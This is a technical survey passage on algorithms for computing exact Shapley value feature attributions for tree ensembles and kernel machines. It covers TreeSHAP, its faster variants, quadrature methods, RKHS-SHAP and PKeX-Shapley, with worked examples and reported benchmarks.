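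The difficulty of computing exact Shapley values depends on both the model and the output being explained. Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds and multiplicative in the odds, but its probability output is neither, and computing exact Shapley values for it is #P-hard in general.

The work is also proportional to the number of products and the number of background points. A kernel machine with 1,000 training points and 100 background points requires 100,000 product games for each explanation. Tree ensembles can also have many leaves, but each leaf's product is short. A feature that the path to a leaf never tests has factor 1 whether it is present or absent, so it drops out of the integrand. A leaf whose path tests eight different features needs only four quadrature nodes, even if the data have thousands of features.

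## TreeSHAP and exact computation for tree ensembles

In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed how to compute exact Shapley values for tree ensembles in polynomial time. They built their algorithm, TreeSHAP, into the boosted-tree library XGBoost. The original algorithm computes path-dependent Shapley values. A later variant computes interventional ones, which can be quite different.

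### The path-dependent value function

A decision tree tests one feature at each internal node and sends the input down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, whose value is the prediction. The path-dependent value function follows the branch that the input $x$ takes whenever the tested feature is present. A test on an absent feature cannot be evaluated, so the function follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training points that went down it. The tree already stores these counts, so the calculation needs no background data.

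As an example, take a tree with two binary features and 100 training points. The root tests $x_1$. The 60 points with $x_1=0$ go to a leaf with value 0. The other 40 go to a node that tests $x_2$, which sends 10 of them ($x_2=0$) to a leaf with value 2 and 30 of them ($x_2=1$) to a leaf with value 10. For the input $(1,1)$ the prediction is 10, and the four coalitions have these values:

| Coalition | Calculation | $v(S)$ |
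|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | $0.6\cdot0+0.4\,(0.25\cdot2+0.75\cdot10)$ | 3.2 |
| {1} | $0.25\cdot2+0.75\cdot10$ | 8 |
| {2} | $0.6\cdot0+0.4\cdot10$ | 4 |
| {1,2} | leaf reached by the input | 10 |

If feature 1 is added first, it contributes 4.8 and feature 2 then contributes 2. If feature 2 is added first, it contributes 0.8 and feature 1 then contributes 6. The path-dependent Shapley values are the averages, 5.4 for feature 1 and 1.4 for feature 2, and they sum to $10-3.2=6.8$.

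Ando Saabas's older heuristic uses only the order in which the tree tests the features, so here it would give 4.8 and 2. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that using a single order can reduce a feature's attribution even when the feature matters more. Their model A tests for fever first and predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B tests for cough first and adds 10 for anyone with a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms, the heuristic's attribution to cough falls from 40 in model A to 25 in model B, while the Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

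The path-dependent game has its own weakness, since it depends on how the tree is arranged. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) notes that two trees that compute the same function can receive different explanations. In the example, if 15 of the 60 training points with $x_1=0$ have $x_2=1$, a tree rebuilt from the same data with $x_2$ at the root makes the same prediction for every input, but now $v(\{1\})=5.6$ and $v(\{2\})\approx6.67$. The attributions change from (5.4, 1.4) to about (2.87, 3.93), which reverses the ranking of the two features.

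This is because the weights at a node are computed from only the training points that reached it. In the original tree, the node that tests $x_2$ lies below the test $x_1=1$, so its weights of 25% and 75% are conditional on $x_1=1$. The root's weights of 60% and 40% are unconditional, even when feature 2 is present. Lundberg and his co-authors describe the path-dependent value as an estimate of the observational one, and for coalition {1} the two are equal. For {2}, the path-dependent value is 4, while the average prediction over the 45 training points with $x_2=1$ is 6.67. TreeSHAP therefore computes exact Shapley values for the path-dependent game, but in general only approximates the observational ones.

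### Tracking every coalition in one traversal

Take a leaf with value $c$ whose path tests $k$ different features. For each of these features, let $a_j=1$ if $x$ passes all the path's tests of feature $j$, and $a_j=0$ otherwise. Let $b_j$ be the product of the training proportions at those tests. The leaf contributes

$$c\prod_{j\in S}a_j\prod_{j\notin S}b_j$$

to $v(S)$, with both products running over the features on the path. This is a product game, and all features off the path are dummies in it. Summing over leaves gives the formula that Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, derives for the whole tree:

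$$\phi_i=\sum_{\text{leaves}}c\,(a_i-b_i)\sum_{s=0}^{k-1}\frac{s!\,(k-s-1)!}{k!}\,E_s^{(i)}.$$

Here $E_s^{(i)}$ is the sum of the products $\prod_{j\in S}a_j\prod_{j\notin S}b_j$ over all coalitions $S$ of $s$ features on the path, with feature $i$ left out of both products. Leaves whose paths never test feature $i$ contribute zero to the sum over leaves.

Evaluating $v$ separately for each coalition would require traversing the tree $2^d$ times. TreeSHAP instead tracks all coalitions together as it descends the tree, and for each leaf it adds up the fractions that reach it separately for each coalition size. These totals are enough because the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size. In the example, the fractions that reach the leaf with value 10 are 0.3 for the empty coalition, 0.75 for {1}, 0.4 for {2} and 1 for {1,2}, so the totals for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 0.3, 1.15 and 1. The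 Shapley weights could not be applied to a single sum of 2.45, because it combines coalitions of different sizes. A path with $k$ features therefore needs $k+1$ numbers instead of $2^k$.

The procedure that updates these numbers on the way down is EXTEND. Let $W_s$ be the total for size $s$, multiplied by the weight $s!\,(k-s)!/(k+1)!$. At the root $k=0$ and $W_0=1$. When the path reaches its $k$-th different feature, with factors $a$ and $b$, EXTEND replaces the old numbers by

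$$W_s\leftarrow\frac{k-s}{k+1}\,b\,W_s+\frac{s}{k+1}\,a\,W_{s-1}.$$

A coalition of size $s$ either excludes the new feature, which gives a factor of $b$, or consists of the new feature and $s-1$ earlier ones, which gives a factor of $a$. The fractions adjust the weights for the longer path. On the way to the leaf with value 10, feature 1 has $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, and feature 2 has $a=1$ and $b=0.75$. Adding feature 1 changes the numbers from (1) to (0.2, 0.5), and adding feature 2 changes them to about (0.1, 0.192, 0.333).

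At the leaf, the attribution to feature $i$ requires the totals for the other features alone. UNWIND obtains them by reversing EXTEND for feature $i$. The order in which the features entered makes no difference to the result, so UNWIND can take out any of them and not only the latest. It solves the update equation backwards, starting from the largest size. Taking feature 1 out of (0.1, 0.192, 0.333) leaves (0.375, 0.5), which sums to 0.875. Multiplying by $c\,(a_1-b_1)=10\times0.6$ gives this leaf's contribution to feature 1, which is 5.25. The other contributions follow in the same way:

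| Leaf value | Contribution to feature 1 | Contribution to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 1.75 |
| Total | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The leaf with value 2 lowers the attribution to feature 2 because the input reaches that leaf only when feature 2 is absent.

TreeSHAP also uses UNWIND while descending the tree. A path may test the same feature more than once, for example age above 30 and later age below 50. When a feature recurs, TreeSHAP removes its old factors with UNWIND, multiplies the new proportion into $b_j$, updates $a_j$, and calls EXTEND with the updated values. Each feature then counts once per path, as the definition of a coalition requires.

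### Running time

In a tree of depth $D$, EXTEND and UNWIND each loop over at most $D+1$ coalition sizes. An internal node needs one call to EXTEND and sometimes one to UNWIND, so it takes $O(D)$ time. A leaf needs one call to UNWIND for each feature on its path, so it takes $O(D^2)$ time. The work at the leaves dominates, so a tree with $L$ leaves takes $O(LD^2)$ time. By linearity, an ensemble of $T$ trees takes $O(TLD^2)$ time.

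Computing Shapley values directly from the definition takes $O(TL\cdot d\cdot2^d)$ time for $d$ features and $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, because each of the $2^d$ coalitions requires a pass over all the leaves and the sum has to be formed for every feature. TreeSHAP takes $O(TLD^2)$ time, where $D$ is the maximum depth. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, $D^2 = d$, so the two expressions differ by a factor of $2^{100}$. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explains a prediction of an XGBoost model of this size in 0.08 seconds. The number of features hardly affects the time, since only the features on each path enter the calculation. TreeSHAP also uses little memory, $O(D^2+d)$.

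Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, checked the TreeSHAP code against direct summation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, whereas they estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to explain the paper's predictions on a medical dataset with 333 features, if the average standard deviation of the estimates were to be reduced to 1% of the tenth-largest attribution.

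Linearity applies to the sum of the trees' outputs, which for a boosted classifier is usually a log-odds score rather than the final yes-or-no label. Exact Shapley values for the label are hard to compute in general.

### The interventional variant

In the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues introduced a second algorithm, which works with one background point at a time. They wanted to explain nonlinear functions of a model's output, such as its loss on each example, and their method requires separate attributions for each background point. The algorithm also gives the interventional Shapley values of the ordinary output. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) presents it for a fixed input $x$ and a single background point $z$, using linearity to reduce the ensemble to a single tree.

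With $x$ and $z$ fixed, every factor in a leaf's product is 0 or 1. If $x$ and $z$ both pass a feature's tests on the path to the leaf, that feature makes no difference. If both fail the tests for any feature, no coalition reaches the leaf. Otherwise, a coalition reaches the leaf exactly when it includes all $p$ features whose tests only $x$ passes and none of the $r$ features whose tests only $z$ passes.

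In a random order, one of the $p$ features switches the leaf on if the other $p-1$ have already arrived and all $r$ are still to come. One of the $r$ features switches it off if all $p$ have arrived and the other $r-1$ have not. A leaf with value $c$ therefore contributes

$$c\,\frac{(p-1)!\,r!}{(p+r)!}\quad\text{to each of the }p\text{ features},\qquad -c\,\frac{p!\,(r-1)!}{(p+r)!}\quad\text{to each of the }r.$$

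In the example, the background consists of the 100 training points, which are of four kinds. For the point (0,0), the leaf with value 10 needs both features from the input, so it gives 5 to each. The leaf with value 2 needs $x_1$ from the input and $x_2$ from the background point, so it gives 1 to feature 1 and −1 to feature 2. The totals are 6 and 4, and the other kinds are simpler:

| Background point | Number of points | Attribution to feature 1 | Attribution to feature 2 |
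|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 45 | 6 | 4 |
| (0,1) | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| (1,1) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The interventional values are (4.2, 2.6), compared with (5.4, 1.4) for the path-dependent game. The whole difference comes from coalition {1}. The path-dependent game fills in feature 2 from the 40 training points with $x_1=1$, of which 75% have $x_2=1$. The interventional game fills it in from all 100 points, of which 45% have $x_2=1$, so $v(\{1\})$ is 5.6 instead of 8. Putting $x_2$ at the root would not change the interventional values, because they depend only on the function the tree computes and the background data.

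This independence usually increases the running time. At a node where $x$ and $z$ take the same branch, the algorithm follows only that branch. Where they take different branches, it follows both and updates $p$ on one side and $r$ on the other. The formulas need only these two counts, so one background point takes $O(L)$ time per tree, and $n$ points take $O(TLn)$ for the ensemble. The factor $n$ replaces $D^2$ and is usually larger. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the documentation of the SHAP software package recommends 100 to 1,000 background points. For trees of depth 6, where $D^2=36$, this suggests roughly 3 to 28 times the work of the path-dependent algorithm, if the constant factors are similar. The interventional variant was nevertheless the package's default at the time.

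Researchers disagree about which variant to use. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses the path-dependent game, citing arguments that the interventional game evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of feature values and that this makes explanations open to manipulation. But path-dependent attributions can change when someone rearranges a tree without changing any prediction, which is hard to defend. Wettenstein and colleagues think path-dependent SHAP is more widely used because it is fast. The later algorithms described below all compute path-dependent values.

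### Trading memory for time

TreeSHAP is fast enough for nearly any purpose when explaining a single prediction, but companies may want to explain every prediction a model makes about millions of customers. Yang, who worked at LinkedIn, gives the example of a random forest with 400 trees of maximum depth 12, where explaining 20 million predictions could take 15 hours on a server with 100 cores.

His first improvement, FastTreeSHAP v1, skips coalitions that contribute nothing. If $x$ fails a test of feature $j$ on the path to a leaf, then $a_j=0$ and every coalition that contains $j$ has weight zero at that leaf, so the algorithm only needs to track coalitions of features whose tests $x$ passes. The failing features can also share one calculation at the leaf, where TreeSHAP calls UNWIND separately for each. If $x$ passes about half the tests, the loops are half as long and there are half as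 many calls, which should reduce the work to a quarter. In practice the speed-up was around 1.5 for all but the smallest models, probably because other parts of the program take time too.

The weighted sums at a leaf depend on $x$ only through the set of features whose tests $x$ passes. FastTreeSHAP v2 computes these sums in advance for all $2^D$ possible sets on a path with $D$ features and stores them in a table. Explaining a prediction then takes one look-up per feature at each leaf, which reduces the running time from $O(TLD^2)$ to $O(TLD)$. Building the tables takes $O(TL\cdot2^D\cdot D)$ time, so the method saves time overall only when there are more than about $2^{D+1}/D$ predictions to explain. This threshold is 22 predictions at depth 6, 205 at depth 10 and 2,341 at depth 14.

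Yang timed all three algorithms on random forests of 100 trees, using one core of an Azure virtual machine with 32 GB of memory. These are the results for 10,000 predictions on Superconductor, a dataset with 81 features for predicting the critical temperature of superconducting materials:

| Maximum depth | TreeSHAP | FastTreeSHAP v1 | FastTreeSHAP v2 | Time v2 spent on tables | Largest table for one tree |
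|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 s | 2.0 s | 1.3 s | under 0.01 s | 2 KB |
| 8 | 90 s | 60 s | 36 s | 0.4 s | 462 KB |
| 12 | 1,067 s | 663 s | 384 s | 30 s | 45 MB |
| 16 | 3,776 s | 2,342 s | 1,988 s | 673 s | 1.76 GB |

Results on the other three datasets were similar, with speed-ups for v2 between 1.1 and 3.0. The attributions agreed with TreeSHAP's to about $10^{-13}$. At depth 16, v2 spent a third of its time building tables. A company that explains new data every day could save the tables instead of rebuilding them, but for this forest they could need up to 176 GB of disk space. Even with the tables already built, v2 was 2.9 times faster at depth 16, far less than the theoretical speed-up of a factor of $D$.

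### Linear TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP also repeats work because many leaves share most of their path. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) removes this repetition and runs in $O(LD)$ time per tree without an exponentially large table. It represents each leaf by a polynomial and adds the polynomials of neighbouring leaves before computing any Shapley values.

For a leaf with value $c$, let $R=c\prod_jb_j$ be its contribution when all features are absent, and let $q_j=a_j/b_j$ be the factor by which this contribution changes when feature $j$ becomes present. The leaf's polynomial is

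$$G(y)=R\prod_j(q_j+y).$$

Its coefficients are elementary symmetric polynomials in the $q_j$, which group the coalitions by size just as the numbers in TreeSHAP do. To get the attribution to feature $i$, divide out the factor for that feature and apply the Shapley weights to the coefficients that remain:

$$\phi_i=(q_i-1)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{G(y)}{q_i+y}\right),\qquad \psi\Bigl(\sum_{s=0}^{r}g_sy^s\Bigr)=\frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{s=0}^{r}\frac{g_s}{\binom{r}{s}}.$$

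The function $\psi$ is linear for polynomials of the same degree, so polynomials from different leaves can be added first and $\psi$ applied once to the sum. In the example, the leaves with values 2 and 10 both lie below the branch $x_1=1$, where $q_1=1/0.4=2.5$. Dividing their polynomials by $q_1+y$ gives $0.2y$ and $4+3y$, which sum to $4+3.2y$. Applying $\psi$ gives $(4+3.2)/2=3.6$, and multiplying by $q_1-1=1.5$ gives 5.4, the full attribution to feature 1. If the polynomials are added before dividing, this takes only one division and one application of $\psi$.

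Leaves at different depths can have polynomials of different degrees. Multiplying a polynomial by $1+y$ raises its degree by one and leaves $\psi$ unchanged, because it amounts to adding a dummy feature, so the algorithm can bring all the polynomials below a node to the same degree and add them. TreeSHAP does up to $D$ reversals at every leaf, each taking $O(D)$ time. Linear TreeSHAP does a fixed number of polynomial operations on each branch, and a binary tree with $L$ leaves has $2L-2$ branches. When a path tests a feature more than once, Linear TreeSHAP subtracts the contribution from the earlier test.

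Each polynomial operation must take $O(D)$ time for this to work, but multiplying polynomials stored as coefficients can take longer. Yu and colleagues therefore store each polynomial as its values at $D+1$ fixed points, so that multiplication and division act on each value separately. In single-core tests on Superconductor and on Adult, a census dataset with 64 features after encoding, their algorithm was the fastest of the four at every depth from 2 to 18. At depth 18 on Superconductor, FastTreeSHAP v2 needed so much memory that it fell back to v1.

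Linear TreeSHAP's weak point is numerical accuracy, because applying $\psi$ to stored values requires the inverse of a Vandermonde matrix, whose rows are the powers of the fixed points. Rounding errors grow exponentially, as they do when recovering a product game's coefficients from evaluations of its polynomial. Li and colleagues found that the matrix's condition number, which measures how much it can magnify these errors, is above 100,000 at depth 20. Double-precision arithmetic then loses about five of its sixteen digits, which is tolerable, but much deeper trees can lose all of them. They add that the public code for Linear TreeSHAP reduces the problem by using fewer points where possible, which raises the complexity from $O(LD)$ to $O(D^3+LD)$.

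To measure the error, Li and colleagues trained decision trees of increasing depth on an advertising dataset with 11 features, few enough to compute the true Shapley values by summing over all coalitions. Averaged over five inputs, Linear TreeSHAP's error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm. The test is harsher than necessary, because a path can contain at most 11 different features, however deep the tree is. An implementation that set its number of points by the number of different features, rather than by depth, should have done better.

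They also replaced the real points with complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, which gives a perfectly conditioned matrix. This helped but did not solve the problem. In a test that used as many points as the tree had levels, the error was about $10^{-8}$ with 35 points and about 10 with 65.

### Quadrature methods

The algorithm that Li and colleagues recommend, TreeGrad-Shap, avoids polynomials altogether. It applies Gauss-Legendre quadrature for product games to all the leaves at once. At a fixed quadrature node $t$, each leaf reduces to a single number,

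$$H=c\prod_j\bigl((1-t)\,b_j+t\,a_j\bigr).$$

The algorithm multiplies these factors on the way down the tree and sums the results on the way up. At each branch, it divides the sum by the factor for the feature tested there and multiplies by $a_i-b_i$. One traversal takes $O(L)$ time and gives every feature's integrand at one quadrature node. The exact rule uses at most $\lceil D/2\rceil$ nodes, so the total time is again $O(LD)$ per tree. Running the traversals one after another requires only $O(L)$ memory.

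The example needs only one quadrature node, $t=1/2$. For feature 1, the remaining factor is $(0.75+1)/2=0.875$ at the leaf with value 10 and $(0.25+0)/2=0.125$ at the leaf with value 2. The attribution is $0.6\,(10\times0.875+2\times0.125)=5.4$.

TreeGrad-Shap is accurate in deep trees because it inverts no matrix and divides only by positive factors. The factors are positive because the training proportions $b_j$ are positive and the quadrature nodes lie strictly between 0 and 1. On the advertising data, TreeGrad-Shap had the smallest errors of all the algorithms that Li and colleagues compared, including the original TreeSHAP.

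Quadrature-TreeSHAP, published by Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu in May 2026, performs the same calculation for Shapley values but always uses eight nodes. A fixed number of nodes suits modern hardware, which can apply one instruction to several numbers at once. It also removes $D$ from the running time, which becomes $O(L)$ per tree. The method also extends to interactions between features.

Eight quadrature nodes are exact for paths with up to 16 different features, which covers ten of the twelve XGBoost models in the paper's main benchmark. For paths with more features, the accuracy is observed empirically but not guaranteed. If a path tested 48 features and all the proportions $b_j$ were close to 0, the integrand would be close to $t^{47}$ for an input that reaches the leaf, and eight nodes would underestimate its integral by about 2%. Such a path is impossible in practice because the product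 of the proportions along a path is the share of the training data that reaches the leaf. With 70,000 training points and at least one in every leaf, 48 proportions must have a geometric mean of at least 0.79.

Wettenstein and colleagues compared their program with XGBoost's implementation of TreeSHAP on an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 processor, and with GPUTreeSHAP, an earlier version of TreeSHAP for graphics processors, on an Nvidia V100. These are some of the times for explaining 1,000 predictions:

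| Dataset (features) | Trees | Depth | Most different features on a path | TreeSHAP, CPU | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, CPU | GPUTreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (14) | 1,000 | 16 | 14 | 7.84 s | 1.31 s | 1.62 s | 0.60 s |
| California Housing (8) | 1,000 | 16 | 8 | 29.03 s | 7.68 s | 8.39 s | 2.71 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (784) | 10,000 | 16 | 16 | 51.80 s | 5.64 s | 14.14 s | 2.43 s |
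| Fashion-MNIST (784) | 1,000 | 52 | 48 | 8.30 s | 0.78 s | depth above its limit of 32 | 0.37 s |

Across the twelve models, the speed-up on the CPU ranged from 1.06 to 10.6 times, with a median of 3.8. The smallest gain was for shallow trees on California Housing, where both programs took about three milliseconds. On the GPU, the speed-up ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 times.

The paper uses the original TreeSHAP as its main baseline because, according to its authors, XGBoost's implementation is the fastest available in practice. One of them, Peng Yu, also led the work on Linear TreeSHAP, whose better theoretical running time evidently does not guarantee a faster program.

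A smaller test in Python compared Quadrature-TreeSHAP with TreeGrad-Shap on nine models, with ten predictions each. Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast. Its advantage was about as large on models where TreeGrad-Shap used only three or four nodes as on the deepest model, where TreeGrad-Shap used 26, so the speedup seems to come more from the implementation than from the number of nodes. The two methods' attributions differed by at most $1.9\times10^{-11}$, even on the model with 48 different features on a path. This agreement is better evidence for the eight-node rule than the speed tests are, and it is far too close to measure with XGBoost's single-precision output.

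Another experiment used increasingly deep trees trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, to check whether the attributions still added up to the right total. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32. Its values for different coalition sizes can vary enormously on a long path, and UNWIND subtracts some of them from others, which magnifies rounding errors. Quadrature-TreeSHAP stayed accurate at all depths tested. Six quadrature nodes gave acceptable results, and using more than eight did not visibly improve them. Errors in individual attributions could cancel and leave the total correct, but the close agreement with TreeGrad-Shap on the deepest model makes that unlikely.

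Few users will have met this instability, since Yang reports that trees in most industrial models are no deeper than 16. For most users the benefit of quadrature is speed, which they can get without changing their code. XGBoost has merged the CPU version, which replaces TreeSHAP from the release after 3.2.0. The SHAP package calls XGBoost's routine to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so those computations become faster too.

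## Kernel methods: RKHS-SHAP and exact product-kernel attribution

A decision tree is a sum of product games, one for each leaf, and each game involves only the few features on that leaf's path. A kernel machine is also a sum of product games, one for each training point, but each game involves all $d$ features. Researchers have developed two Shapley methods for kernel machines. RKHS-SHAP has a closed form for the value of each coalition but not for the Shapley values. PKeX-Shapley computes exact Shapley values, but for a different game from the one RKHS-SHAP uses.

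### Kernel machines and mean embeddings

A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input $x$ with all $n$ training points $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$ and taking a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,k(x,x^{(i)}).$$

Training sets the coefficients $\alpha_i$. Support vector machines, kernel ridge regression and the mean prediction of a Gaussian process all have this form. A product kernel multiplies together one similarity per feature, $k(x,x')=\prod_jk_j(x_j,x'_j)$. The most common is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, with factors $\exp(-(x_j-x'_j)^2/2\ell^2)$. Each factor is 1 when the two values agree and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the lengthscale $\ell$.

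As a small example, take two binary features and let each factor be 1 if the values agree and 1/2 if they differ. Suppose the training points are (0,0) with target 0 and (1,1) with target 15. The kernel machine that fits both exactly is

$$f(x)=16\,k\bigl(x,(1,1)\bigr)-4\,k\bigl(x,(0,0)\bigr),$$

which predicts 6 for the two inputs it has not seen, (1,0) and (0,1).

Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains all the kernel machines one can build with it. Each input $x$ has a representative $\psi_x$ in this space, and for any function $f$ in the space, the inner product $\langle f,\psi_x\rangle$ equals the prediction $f(x)$. If $X$ is drawn from a distribution of inputs, the average of $\psi_X$ is the distribution's kernel mean embedding $\mu$, and $\langle f,\mu\rangle$ equals the average of $f(X)$. A conditional mean embedding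 is the same average taken over a conditional distribution, such as that of age given income.

### RKHS-SHAP

Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, use embeddings to compute the value of a coalition. With a product kernel, $\psi_x$ is a (tensor) product of one piece per feature, so the pieces for the present features can come from $x$ and the rest from an embedding of the absent features:

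$$v(S)=\bigl\langle f,\;\psi_{x_S}\otimes\mu_{\bar S}\bigr\rangle.$$

The value is interventional if $\mu_{\bar S}$ embeds the marginal distribution of the absent features, and observational if it embeds their distribution given $x_S$.

In practice one estimates the embedding from the $n$ training points. Write $k_S$ for the product of the factors in $S$. Both estimators then have the form

$$\hat v(S)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,k_S(x,x^{(i)})\sum_{l=1}^nw_l\,k_{\bar S}(x^{(l)},x^{(i)}),$$

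and they differ only in the weights:

$$\text{interventional: }w_l=\frac1n,\qquad\text{observational: }w=(K_S+n\lambda I)^{-1}k_S(X,x).$$

Here $K_S$ is the matrix of similarities between the training points on the features in $S$, $k_S(X,x)$ is the vector of their similarities to $x$ on those features, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse.

Exchanging the two sums shows what these formulas compute:

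$$\hat v(S)=\sum_{l=1}^nw_l\,f\bigl(x_S,x^{(l)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

Each training point in turn supplies the absent features, and the estimate is a weighted average of the resulting predictions. The interventional weights are equal, while the observational weights are largest for training points that resemble $x$ on the features in $S$. For the input (1,0) in the example, coalition {1} has interventional value $(f(1,0)+f(1,1))/2=10.5$. Its observational value is $f(1,1)=15$ when $\lambda$ is close to 0, because (1,1) is the only training point with $x_1=1$.

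This helps most in the observational case. The usual alternative estimates a conditional density for every coalition, draws samples from it and runs the model on them, with new samples for every input. RKHS-SHAP needs one matrix inversion per coalition, which takes $O(n^3)$ time, or $O(b^3+b^2n)$ with an approximation that replaces the kernel with $b$ numerical features. It still has to estimate the conditional distribution, and the result depends on $\lambda$ and the lengthscale. The observational weights also may not sum to 1. For the full coalition in the example they sum to 0.8, so the formula would give 4.8 instead of the prediction 6, and using $f(x)$ directly is better for that coalition.

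For kernels that are not products, such as the Matérn kernel, Chau and colleagues average the predictions at the training points themselves, $\sum_lw_lf(x^{(l)})$. Estimation is harder because this average no longer fixes the present features at their values in $x$.

RKHS-SHAP obtains the Shapley values as KernelSHAP does, from a weighted linear regression on the coalition values rather than from a closed-form expression. The regression is exact only if it includes all $2^d$ coalitions. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, Chau and colleagues used 10,000 coalitions out of about 1.07 billion. The estimated Shapley values therefore have sampling error, even though RKHS-SHAP computes each coalition value analytically.

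### The banana experiments

Chau and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 points from a two-dimensional "banana" distribution, for which the true Shapley values are known. The first feature, $X_1$, is normal with mean 0 and variance 10. The second, $X_2$, is $(X_1^2-10)/b$ plus standard normal noise, so the points lie along a curve that bends most when $b=1$ and is almost flat when $b=100$. They fitted kernel ridge regression to the target $(X_1^2-10)/b+X_2$ and used $R^2$ to measure how well the estimated Shapley values matched the true ones.

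For interventional values, RKHS-SHAP and KernelSHAP had identical scores at all five settings of $b$ because both average the same predictions over the same background points. RKHS-SHAP was much faster in tests with 100 to 5,000 points because it averages first. For each coalition, it computes the average similarity of every training point to the background once and reuses it for every input. Explaining all $n$ training points then takes about $n^2$ operations per coalition, compared with $n^3$ for evaluating the kernel machine separately on every combination of input and background point. Most users would see a smaller gap, since the test gave KernelSHAP the whole training set as background and KernelSHAP's documentation recommends a subsample.

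For observational values, RKHS-SHAP scored higher at every setting than a method that fits a multivariate Gaussian to the features and samples from its conditional distributions. However, the "true" values used for scoring are wrong for most settings. Chau and colleagues take the expected output given $X_2=x_2$ to be $2x_2$, which would be correct if $X_2$ had no noise. Noise makes up only 0.5% of the variance of $X_2$ at $b=1$, so the error there is small. It makes up a third at $b=10$ and 98% at $b=100$, where the correct expectation is close to $x_2$. The advantage over the Gaussian method is therefore convincing only for the most curved data, where a Gaussian should fit worst.

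With two features there are only four coalitions, so the experiment does not test the regression step. Chau and colleagues also applied RKHS-SHAP to six real datasets, the largest with 71 features and 1.8 million records of players in the video game League of Legends. The attributions looked plausible, but nobody knows the true observational values for such data.

### Robustness and the Shapley regulariser

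An explanation is hard to trust if it changes completely when the input changes slightly. Chau and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to a sufficiently smooth kernel machine. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $\sqrt\delta$ in every feature. With an RBF kernel, the interventional Shapley values satisfy

$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|\le2\,\|f\|\,\sqrt{1-e^{-d\delta/2\ell^2}},$$

where $\|f\|$ is the norm of $f$ in the RKHS. The observational bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{2M}$, where $M$ limits the squared norms of the conditional embeddings, viewed as functions of $x_S$, across all coalitions. The theorem assumes that $M$ is finite, which is difficult to check from data.

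The difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ is also bounded, by $\sqrt2\,\|f\|$ times the same square root, so the attributions are stable for the same reason as the predictions. The guarantee is useful only when $\|f\|$ is small, and a kernel machine that fits noisy data closely can have a norm much larger than the range of its predictions. The bound on the attributions also covers only exact Shapley values. Estimates from regressions on different samples of coalitions can differ even at the same input.

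Because the Shapley value of a feature is linear in $f$, Chau and colleagues can also penalise it during training. Their Shapley regulariser adds the mean squared Shapley value of a chosen feature to the training loss, and kernel ridge regression still has a closed-form solution. In a simulation with five features, they added noise to the most influential one at test time. The interventional penalty kept the error on noisy data close to the error on clean data, but raised the error on clean data. For a sensitive feature, they recommend the observational penalty, which, unlike the interventional one, also reduced the influence of a second feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the sensitive one.

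### PKeX-Shapley

The regression over coalitions would be unnecessary if the coalition values formed a sum of product games. PKeX-Shapley, the algorithm of Mohammadi and colleagues whose forward and backward passes compute the Shapley values of a product game, achieves this by redefining what it means for a feature to be absent. It replaces the kernel factor of each absent feature by 1:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\prod_{j\in S}k_j(x_j,x_j^{(i)}).$$

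This is a sum of $n$ product games, one per training point, with coefficients $\alpha_i$. Running both passes for each training point and summing the results with these weights gives all $d$ attributions exactly in $O(d^2n)$ time. The tables of intermediate results also take $O(d^2n)$ memory. With 1,000 features and 1,000 training points, they hold about a billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes in double precision.

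Mohammadi and colleagues used exact Shapley values to measure the error introduced by regression on sampled coalitions. They trained support vector machines on synthetic data with 10 to 50 features and estimated the Shapley values of the same game by regression, evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement. They summed the relative errors over all features and averaged the totals over 100 inputs. With 10 features, 200 coalitions gave a total error of about 0.005. With 50 features, the total was above 9 with 200 coalitions, still above 1 (2% per feature) with 10,000, and about 0.05 with 100,000. Relative error can overstate the problem for features whose true attribution is close to zero, but 200 coalitions are clearly too few for 50 features.

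The passes were also numerically stable. For Gaussian process models with up to 1,000 features, the attributions summed to the correct total within about $2\times10^{-12}$. A version that recovers the polynomial coefficients with a Fourier transform was off by 0.01 at 50 features and by $5\times10^7$ at 100.

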